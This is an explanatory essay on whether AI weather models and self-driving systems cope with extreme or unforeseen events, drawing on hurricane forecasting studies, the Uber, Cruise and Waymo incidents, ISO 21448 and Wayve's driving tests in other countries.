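Neither side in this dispute tested gray swans as the hurricane experiment defined them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that Zhang and colleagues defined a record separately for each weather variable, grid point and month, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Wessel and colleagues used almost the same definition, but also separated the hours of the day. A mild January night can therefore count as record heat. Under their study's main definition of truth, 2022 had more than two record cases for every land point on the grid.

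London broke its July temperature record on the afternoon of 19 July 2022, but a global model's training data included many hotter afternoons in deserts and elsewhere. Although the model must still predict that such heat can reach London, it does not have to produce a temperature absent from its training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about the Dubai storm and adds that transfer from other regions may work when they contain good analogues.

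FourCastNet may be unable to extrapolate from weak hurricanes to strong ones, and newer models may still forecast record heat better than physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. Their scores do not separate records that were new only to one place from any that were new to the whole planet. Temperature is also easier to forecast than rain or hurricane winds because it changes more smoothly across space and time.

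### Better tracks, weaker winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than temperature. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated GenCast, FGN and a newer version of FourCastNet on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. Of the 2025 storms, 41 met their requirements for scoring tracks. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90 per cent of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent.

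Both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analyses on average. The AI models had trained first on ERA5, where cyclone winds are too weak, and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, where they are stronger. Even after the second stage, their storms were about as strong as those in ERA5. This suggests that the earlier data still influenced them, although the study was not designed to isolate that effect.

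The hurricane experiment had a similar pattern. The models without strong storms in their training data predicted the tracks about as well as the others, but forecast intensities that were far too low. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, and Sun and colleagues point out that these winds are not rare. A model can therefore learn from ordinary weather to predict the path of a Category 5 storm, but not its intensity.

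| Study | AI models | Events | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | FourCastNet, retrained | 20 Category 5 cyclones | Same model with and without strong storms in training | No extrapolation, some transfer between oceans |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly deterministic | Local records for heat, cold and wind | One high-resolution physics-based run | Physics-based model better |
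| Wessel and colleagues, 2026 | GenCast and FGN, probabilistic | Local heat records on land, 2022 | Physics-based ensemble | AI better |
| Chalumeau and colleagues, 2026 | GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, probabilistic | 178 cyclones of Category 1 to 5 | Physics-based ensemble | AI better on tracks, winds too weak |

Only the first study controlled what the models were trained on. The models in the third and fourth studies had trained on decades of heat waves and cyclones, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform without such examples. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, with different models and storms, in which an American physics-based ensemble forecast tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

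### Manufacturing storms that have not happened

If AI models need strong storms in their training data, their builders could add artificial ones. Giving rare storms more weight in training would be simpler, but it would not help with a gray swan, because the data contain no example to weight. Before creating artificial storms, someone must decide what kind to create.

One way to obtain examples of rare storms is to train a second AI model to generate them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that produces sequences of rainfall maps. Its developers set a boundary marking off the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and removed all 96 storm records beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. They then gave StormGen the first rainfall of each removed storm and instructed it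 to produce an extreme storm. Many of the generated storms fell beyond the boundary, and some came close to the longest and most intense of the removed storms.

This is some evidence against a general rule that learned models cannot produce anything more extreme than their training data. But generating a storm is easier than forecasting one. StormGen was instructed to make its storms extreme, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that Lee would become extreme. A generated storm can also be more intense than any in the data without being physically realistic or having the right probability. Before StormGen, Sun and colleagues thought physics-based models were a more promising source of artificial cyclones.

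Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made an extreme storm out of an ordinary forecast. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes to the starting weather that would send it west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had gone in 2012. Their method repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions to reduce a total of three terms:

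J = (forecast − target)² + αᵢ × (size of the changes)² + αₜ × (jump in the first hour)²

The first term pushes the storm towards the chosen place and strength, the second keeps the starting weather close to what occurred, and the third suppresses unrealistic noise. The researchers choose αᵢ and αₜ, which set how much each penalty counts. After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa.

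The method requires someone to have thought of the outcome first, and in this case it was already known from Sandy. Hakim and Agrawal contrast gray swans with *black swans*, which nobody knows about until they happen and which their search therefore cannot look for. The search also doesn't estimate how likely an outcome is. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, none produced anything like the altered storm, so that storm may be extremely unlikely.

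### Finding rare events and their probabilities

A physics-based model can estimate how often a rare event should occur if it simulates enough years, but this takes a lot of computing. A heat wave with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 400 simulated summers. *Rare-event sampling* is more efficient. It runs many simulations side by side, stops those that are unlikely to lead to the event, and copies the promising ones with small changes. The method tracks the copying and corrects for it when estimating the event's probability.

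It is hard to tell early which simulations are promising. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI model for this and ran the simulations with a simplified physics-based climate model. With 400 simulations, they correctly estimated the frequency of week-long heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about one in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the new method generally reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 100.

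The AI model had trained on 100 years of output from the climate model. When the researchers ran it 50,000 times by itself, it got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves expected every decade or so. It still ranked the simulations well enough to guide the search. This fits a warning from the hurricane experiment that very long runs of an AI climate model may add no reliable information about events beyond its training data.

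Extreme value theory, the method used for bank losses, gave a range that included the right frequencies but was up to four times as wide for the rarest heat waves. It also cannot describe how a heat wave develops, whereas rare-event sampling produces complete simulations of the weather before and during the event. Lancelin and colleagues suggest that AI weather models could train on such simulations, though they did not test this.

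People using the method must choose the event in advance, such as a high average temperature over France for seven days in August. They need not know which weather pattern will cause it, because the physics-based model generates the pattern. The river engineer's outcome, flooding by any route, is similar, but here the simulation also shows the route. The accuracy of the results depends on the simulation, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine whether the frequencies in their simplified climate model match those of the real world.

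### Building in the physics

A builder who adds a physical law to a network does not have to imagine any particular storm. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the forces on the circling air nearly balance above the lowest layer of the atmosphere:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, and r is the distance from the centre. The right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation, where V is the wind speed and f depends on latitude. This rule is called *gradient-wind balance*, and a developer could penalise a network during training whenever its forecasts broke it.

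Sun and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Even when FourCastNet had trained on the full record and forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, its forecasts broke the balance rule within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. Models trained without strong storms did not break it noticeably more. Breaking the rule therefore does not seem to be why those models failed, since a weak storm can satisfy it as well as a strong one. Chalumeau and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models. Their storms' winds were too weak but still rose as pressure fell, almost as closely as in ECMWF's analyses.

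Other researchers keep a complete physics-based model and use AI for part of the work. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a case in which a detailed regional model simulated the July 2023 floods in North China, while an AI model supplied the weather at the region's edges. Forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a physics-based global model supplied the edges. This arrangement suits the strengths found in the cyclone studies, because the AI model handles the large-scale pattern and the physics-based model handles the local extreme.

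Builders of such a hybrid need to include the processes that make a storm severe, at a fine enough scale, but they don't need to have seen or imagined the storm itself. The hybrid that Hakim and Agrawal used was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, because it solves physical equations on a grid with points 2.8 degrees apart. Before they altered anything, its forecast for Fiona reached a pressure of 976 hPa, while the real storm was at 930 to 935 hPa.

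## Three self-driving car failures and what their designers had assumed

Unlike a weather model, a self-driving car has to act on its predictions within seconds. Its builders decide in advance which kinds of object the software can recognise, how each kind is likely to move, and what the car should do after a collision or when the software is unsure. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each had a serious failure in an American city, caused more by these decisions than by broken equipment.

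### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

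The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change.

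| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

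The woman was crossing the road the whole time. A few of her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them.

A second design decision took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and start slowing the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

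The delay did less harm than the wrong predictions. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, longer than the time left. To stop before hitting her, the car would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, when the software still expected a bicycle to continue along the next lane. Uber later removed the delay and let braking force build four times as fast. With both changes, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at roughly 23 miles per hour, a speed she would have been more likely to survive.

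The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians and measured their speed, but it never labelled this woman as a pedestrian.

Jaywalking was a known unknown to Uber, even though its software made almost no provision for it. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

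Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and attributed that failure to her being distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

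The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

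After the crash, Uber's engineers made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and added crossing the road outside a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is limited evidence, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid and had changed several things at once. Keeping the history is the more general fix, since it should help with any moving object the software has trouble labelling, including kinds no engineer has considered.

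### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong type of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi slowed slightly just before it hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car (Axios, 2024), but concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024).

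The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, which it was designed to handle by pulling over. Instead of staying where it was, the taxi moved forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also had the taxi's location wrong and failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the curb. By then most of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi stopped. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her.

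Pulling over makes sense after most side collisions, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is underneath the car. A human driver who had just seen someone land in front of the car, and could no longer see her, would suspect that she was underneath without needing to know which part of the car had been hit. The taxi's software had tracked the woman until moments before the impact, but apparently did not use this information when it chose its response. Uber's software had similarly stopped using positions it had already measured.

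The specification covered frontal collisions and emergency stops, so in that sense a correct response was available and the software selected the wrong one. It is less clear whether anything in the specification represented a person trapped under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and claimed that the taxi would have remained stationary with the new software. Like Uber, Cruise made this claim about the same crash that had prompted the fix.

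Cruise paid for both outside investigations, so some caution about the evidence is appropriate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. Cruise acknowledges that the state's reasons included a failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Koopman (2024) reports that the company then dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

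### Waymo in San Francisco: hundreds of cars waiting for help

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had prepared its cars to treat a traffic light that loses power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

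However, a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it then waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

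KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That might be plenty in ordinary conditions. If each car needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 30 cars will need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 70 do is below one in a billion. But in a blackout, the cars' needs are no longer independent, because the same event affects many of them at once. If it leaves 800 cars near dark traffic signals and one in ten needs help, those cars alone need 80 operators. Fund managers had a similar problem in August 2007, when many sold the same shares at once.

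Philip Koopman, an engineer and self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence fits his description, since most cars handled most dark signals correctly, and it is reasonable for a single car to wait for an answer. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Such a jam is hard to clear if the company's system treats each car independently, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

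*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that city agencies identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believed many more had gone unreported. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

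Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge". The agencies answered that power cuts and earthquakes will happen, whatever the industry calls them. Part of the failure had also happened before, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response during an emergency in June 2025. It seems that Waymo had planned for dark signals and the city had planned for blackouts, but nobody had worked out how many requests for help the cars would send at the same time.

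Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation, and it gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge. These repairs should help in the next blackout, but hundreds of cars can get stuck together for other reasons. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that more than 100,000 people had come to see fireworks, and that some were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. The city now takes a precaution that does not depend on predicting what would go wrong. It uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

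### ISO 21448 and its four groups of scenarios

Carmakers have a safety standard for failures in which no part breaks. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", in 2022. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a short circuit or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the design leaves something out or because the technology is not good enough, even though everything works as intended. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

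| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to make areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. They can reduce the risk from a known hazard by improving the car or restricting where and when it drives. They search for unknown hazards with road tests, simulations and analysis, and any hazard they find moves from area 3 to area 2. Since they can never finish this search, they also need evidence that the car would rarely meet the hazards they have not found.

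This table concerns what the developers know, whereas Dietterich's definition concerns what the system can represent. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber knew the danger of jaywalkers, so the scenario belonged in area 2, but it relied on a safety driver, who was distracted, to deal with it. Searching for more unknown hazards would not have prevented that crash.

The Cruise accident is a better candidate for area 3, at least if its engineers had never considered that a car might pull over with someone beneath it. The blackout is harder to place, because one car waiting at a dark signal for a minute poses little danger, but hundreds of waiting cars can block an ambulance. A developer who sorts scenarios for one car at a time could put dark signals in area 1 and miss the danger from a fleet.

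ISO 21448 also divides causes into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance, and Uber's crash involved both. The unstable labels were a performance problem, while the missing goal for jaywalkers and the rule that discarded tracking history were specification faults. Better recognition of pedestrians or better rules for objects that the software recognised poorly might have prevented the crash.

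### How many kinds of surprise are left

Even a diligent search may leave most of area 3 untouched. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles on average. The car will then meet a surprise of some kind every 100,000 miles on average. If engineers find and fix 1,000 kinds, they remove 1 per cent of the surprises, and the car will still meet one about every 101,000 miles.

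More driving reduces the rate only slowly. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In the imaginary example, a fleet that had driven this far would have met about 2,700 of the 100,000 kinds. Fixing all 2,700 would reduce the rate by less than 3 per cent. Halving the rate would take about 6.9 billion miles, or some 35 years at Waymo's latest pace of 50 million miles a quarter.

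The result depends on how the surprises are distributed. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, the fleet would also meet one surprise every 100,000 miles. But it would have met each kind about 27 times, and its engineers could have fixed them all. The overall rate of surprises is the same in both cases, so engineers cannot tell from it how much work remains.

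Counting the kinds of surprise seen exactly once, as the butterfly collector did with species, can help distinguish the long-tailed case from the short-tailed one. In the long-tailed case, the fleet would have met about 2,640 kinds exactly once. Dividing that number by the miles driven gives an estimated rate of one new kind every 103,000 miles, which matches the true rate. In the short-tailed case, the fleet would have met almost no kinds exactly once. As with the butterflies, the estimate fails if the source of the data changes, for example when the company expands into new cities or climates.

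The arithmetic also assumes that each repair fixes one kind of surprise. Some repairs fix several, such as keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes. A general precaution can cover many kinds, since a car does not need to identify an obstacle to stop for it. But such a precaution may itself fail, as it did when Cruise's taxi pulled over and when Waymo's cars waited for help, both meant as safe responses to trouble.

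### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Engineers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for a car to meet them on the road. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes, including the camera images and lidar readings a car would receive. Waymo based it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant.

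This is a strong reply to the 35-year calculation. If engineers could generate half of the 100,000 kinds and fix the car's response to them, they would halve the rate of surprises without any more driving. They would not need to imagine every scene themselves, because a program could vary scenes and search for the ones the car handles badly. Researchers attacking KataGo found its weakness in much the same way.

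But a generated scene is useful only if it is accurate enough, and accuracy is hardest to check for the rarest events. Waymo can compare a simulated rainy street with thousands of real ones, but it has few, if any, lidar recordings of an elephant on a road. A mistake in the scene could train the car to respond wrongly or hide a real weakness.

The simulation must also include the part of the system that fails. A single simulated car at a dark traffic signal would have stopped, asked for confirmation and waited, as Waymo intended. To find the problem of December 2025, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the remote operators who answered their requests. Even a realistic model of road scenes does not simulate that interaction by itself.

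Designers can also fail to fix a hazard they know about, even one as easy to imagine as a flooded street. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and issued a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. A Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November the company paused its San Francisco service when cars got stuck on flooded streets. By then, floods had been in area 2 of ISO 21448, which covers known hazards, for at least six months.

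### What crash rates can settle

Defenders of self-driving cars reply that individual failures matter less than how often the cars crash. Human drivers also handle some rare situations badly, and they cause many more crashes because they are tired, drunk or distracted. A car that sometimes fails in a strange way could still save many lives.

Waymo's figures support this reply. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the company counted 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles in five urban areas than it would expect from human drivers. It also counted 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer in which pedestrians were injured. Clubic puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, 55 of them serious. Together with the percentages, this implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury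 crashes, three of them serious, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026, of which 58 would have been serious.

The figure for human drivers is Waymo's own estimate. Waymo raised the number of injury crashes in police reports by 32 per cent, because people do not report every minor crash. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

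Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. An average over a few American cities is therefore an uncertain estimate of how the cars would compare with human drivers in another American city, and even more uncertain for another country.

These rates put a limit on the harm rare surprises can be doing. In the imaginary long-tailed world, 271 million miles would contain about 2,700 surprises, while Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes from all causes. If real surprises were as common as in the example, the cars must have got through more than nine out of ten of them without injuring anyone. The long-tail arithmetic counts unexpected events, though it is easy to misread as a count of accidents.

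Critics question what the comparison measures, because Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars without automatic braking. Part of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from features that a new car with a human driver could also have. This matters when judging whether the driving software is better than a person, but less when judging whether the cars make streets safer.

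Even a long driving record can miss the rarest dangers. Waymo has not driven far enough to report a separate rate for fatal crashes. A danger that arises on average once in 300 million miles has about a 40 per cent chance of not appearing in 271 million. Uber's shorter record before the Tempe crash did not reveal how its software handled jaywalkers. From September 2016 to March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

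Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that such totals can understate edge cases and traffic jams. The ambulance's 40-minute wait in San Francisco, for example, does not count as a crash. A fleet may also have an excellent record in ordinary weeks and still fail all at once in an earthquake, because its cars share software, a communications network and remote operators. SFMTA therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises with the city to test them.

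## Driving systems sent to countries they were not trained in

Crash records from a few American cities are poor evidence of how a self-driving car would perform abroad. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that moving a driving system trained only in the United States to Britain, with no further training, "currently seems exceedingly ambitious". Human drivers regularly make the same move, if with some discomfort. They use the example to argue more broadly that machine learning neglects unknown unknowns because its mathematics leaves no room for them. Several companies have since taken driving systems across borders, so the example can be checked, though it is an imperfect test of the broader argument.

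### What reinforcement learning takes as fixed

Lehman and colleagues mainly criticise *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. KataGo learned this way, with wins as the reward. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a car, the state might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the actions might be steering and braking, and the reward might be progress towards the destination minus a large penalty for hitting something. Fixed probabilities determine which state follows each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the car got there.

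The program looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the following total as large as possible on average:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a collision ten seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its full penalty, and one a minute away counts for about a quarter of 1 per cent. Builders can move γ closer to 1, but this tends to slow learning.

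The usual theory assumes that a program will work in the same environment it trained in, and that this environment will never change. These assumptions do little harm in a board game but matter more on a road. Training also usually divides experience into separate *episodes*, such as single trips, that each start afresh. A robot may learn to strain its motors to finish a trip slightly sooner, because the wear disappears when the next episode begins, whereas in real use it accumulates.

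The usual objective also ignores how much results vary. Two taxis may both average 40 minutes, one varying by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20. They score equally under the objective, though a passenger with a train to catch would prefer the first. Some methods penalise variation or prepare for the worst case, but only across the situations that the builders supplied. Training a single car also does not account for the risk that hundreds of cars with the same software will fail together, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.

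Researchers have relaxed many of these limits. In some versions of the Markov decision process, the program sees only part of the state, or the probabilities are known only to within a range. Lehman and colleagues reply that nearly all such versions still require a researcher to state in numbers what may vary. An engineer can set a range for how well tyres grip a wet road, which makes grip a known unknown, but can't set one for a type of vehicle that hasn't been invented yet.

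### Two ways to prepare for an open world

Lehman and colleagues also suggest that optimising against the risks people anticipate can increase the danger from others. One of their examples is aircraft fuel. If every flight in training lands at its planned destination, spare fuel only adds weight, and a program that optimises thoroughly will carry almost none. It will outperform a cautious planner on every flight its builders imagined, but do much worse if the destination airport closes.

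They illustrate this effect with a diagram rather than an experiment, and it need not always occur. If the builders had included strong headwinds, the program would have learned to carry a reserve, which would also have helped when the airport closed. The danger is greatest when a general precaution has a drawback in every situation the builders listed and helps in none of them.

Most machine learning follows a strategy the paper calls *anticipate-and-train*. Developers collect varied problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy until it stops improving, and release it hoping it will generalise to whatever they missed.

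Evolution follows a different strategy, *diversify-and-filter*. It keeps producing varied organisms, and later events eliminate those poorly suited to survive them. Nobody lists those events in advance. Many of these events come from other organisms, whose adaptations create new dangers and opportunities. Almost any feature of an organism can change, including how it learns, so evolution is not limited to one design. Lehman and colleagues think science and market competition largely work this way too.

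Lehman and colleagues use the zebra mussel as their main example of robustness to Knightian uncertainty, by which they roughly mean unknown unknowns. By their definition, a robust system succeeds in situations that no one could foresee, or at least fails gracefully. The mussel travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although it had not evolved in American lakes, it spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

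### Wayve's moves to America, Germany and Japan

Wayve, a London company, trains one driving model on large amounts of recorded driving and does not use detailed maps. It expanded to the United States in October 2024 and published results the following March. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the improvements as multiples but does not define what Wayve measured. The table shows the first American result as 1, on the assumption that all the multiples are relative to it.

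| Where the model drove | Local data in its training | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1 |
| United States | 100 hours | 5 |
| United States | 500 hours | 40 |
| Germany, after training on British and American data | None | 3 |

The first American drives therefore tested the model in a country it had not been trained in, and it did worse than in Britain. Wayve then collected 500 hours of American driving in eight weeks. In its press release, reprinted in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, Wayve claims only that the model was "approaching" its British performance. EV Magazine and UKTN (2025) describe its performance in the two countries as equal.

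The German result was better than the first American one, but by then the model had learned to keep right on American roads. The German result was still worse than the American result after 100 hours of American data. More varied training seems to have improved the model's driving on arrival in a new country, but not to have replaced experience of that country.

In Japan, where traffic drives on the left as in Britain, Wayve's model completed drives on the first day. UKTN (2025) reports that a month of local data doubled the model's score on the company's own measure. According to EVMagz, Japanese data made up 1 per cent of the total after that month and 2 per cent after three months. Even 1 per cent can be a lot of driving, since it would be 10,000 hours if the total were a million.

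EVMagz also reports that scores eventually rose by up to 275 per cent in Japan and 150 per cent in Britain. Because scores rose in Britain too, much of the Japanese gain may have come from general improvements to the model, and the same could be true of the American gain.

In its widest test, Wayve ran one model in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without fine-tuning it for any region. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of driving, all with human supervision. The training data included nothing from about 13 of the cities and only sparse data from partners for about 42. But Wayve's own fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so a new city was often in a country where the model already had training data.

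The number of cities later passed 500. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invests in Wayve, calls this driving "zero-shot", a term for doing a task without training on it. Here it means only that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for each city. By then the training data came from more than 70 countries. As that number grows, fewer countries are left for testing how the model copes without local data.

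### Tesla and Waymo switch to the left

In September 2025, Tesla released its supervised driving software, developed in America, in Australia and New Zealand. DriveLife (2025) describes this as the first public release in countries that drive on the left. According to zecar's *Tesla Rolls Out Full Self Driving In Right-Hand Drive Markets*, local conditions had required "significant retraining", so the release did not test the system in countries it had not been trained for. The driver must also pay constant attention.

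Waymo took more precautions in London. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported in January that people were driving about 24 Waymo cars around the city to map it and collect data. By April, Waymo (2026) had tested its system on a closed course, gathered tens of thousands of miles from human drivers in London, and trained the system in a simulation of the city. It then let the cars drive themselves, with specialists at the wheel. At 15 miles per hour, even 20,000 miles would take more than 1,300 hours, over twice the hours of driving that Wayve used in America.

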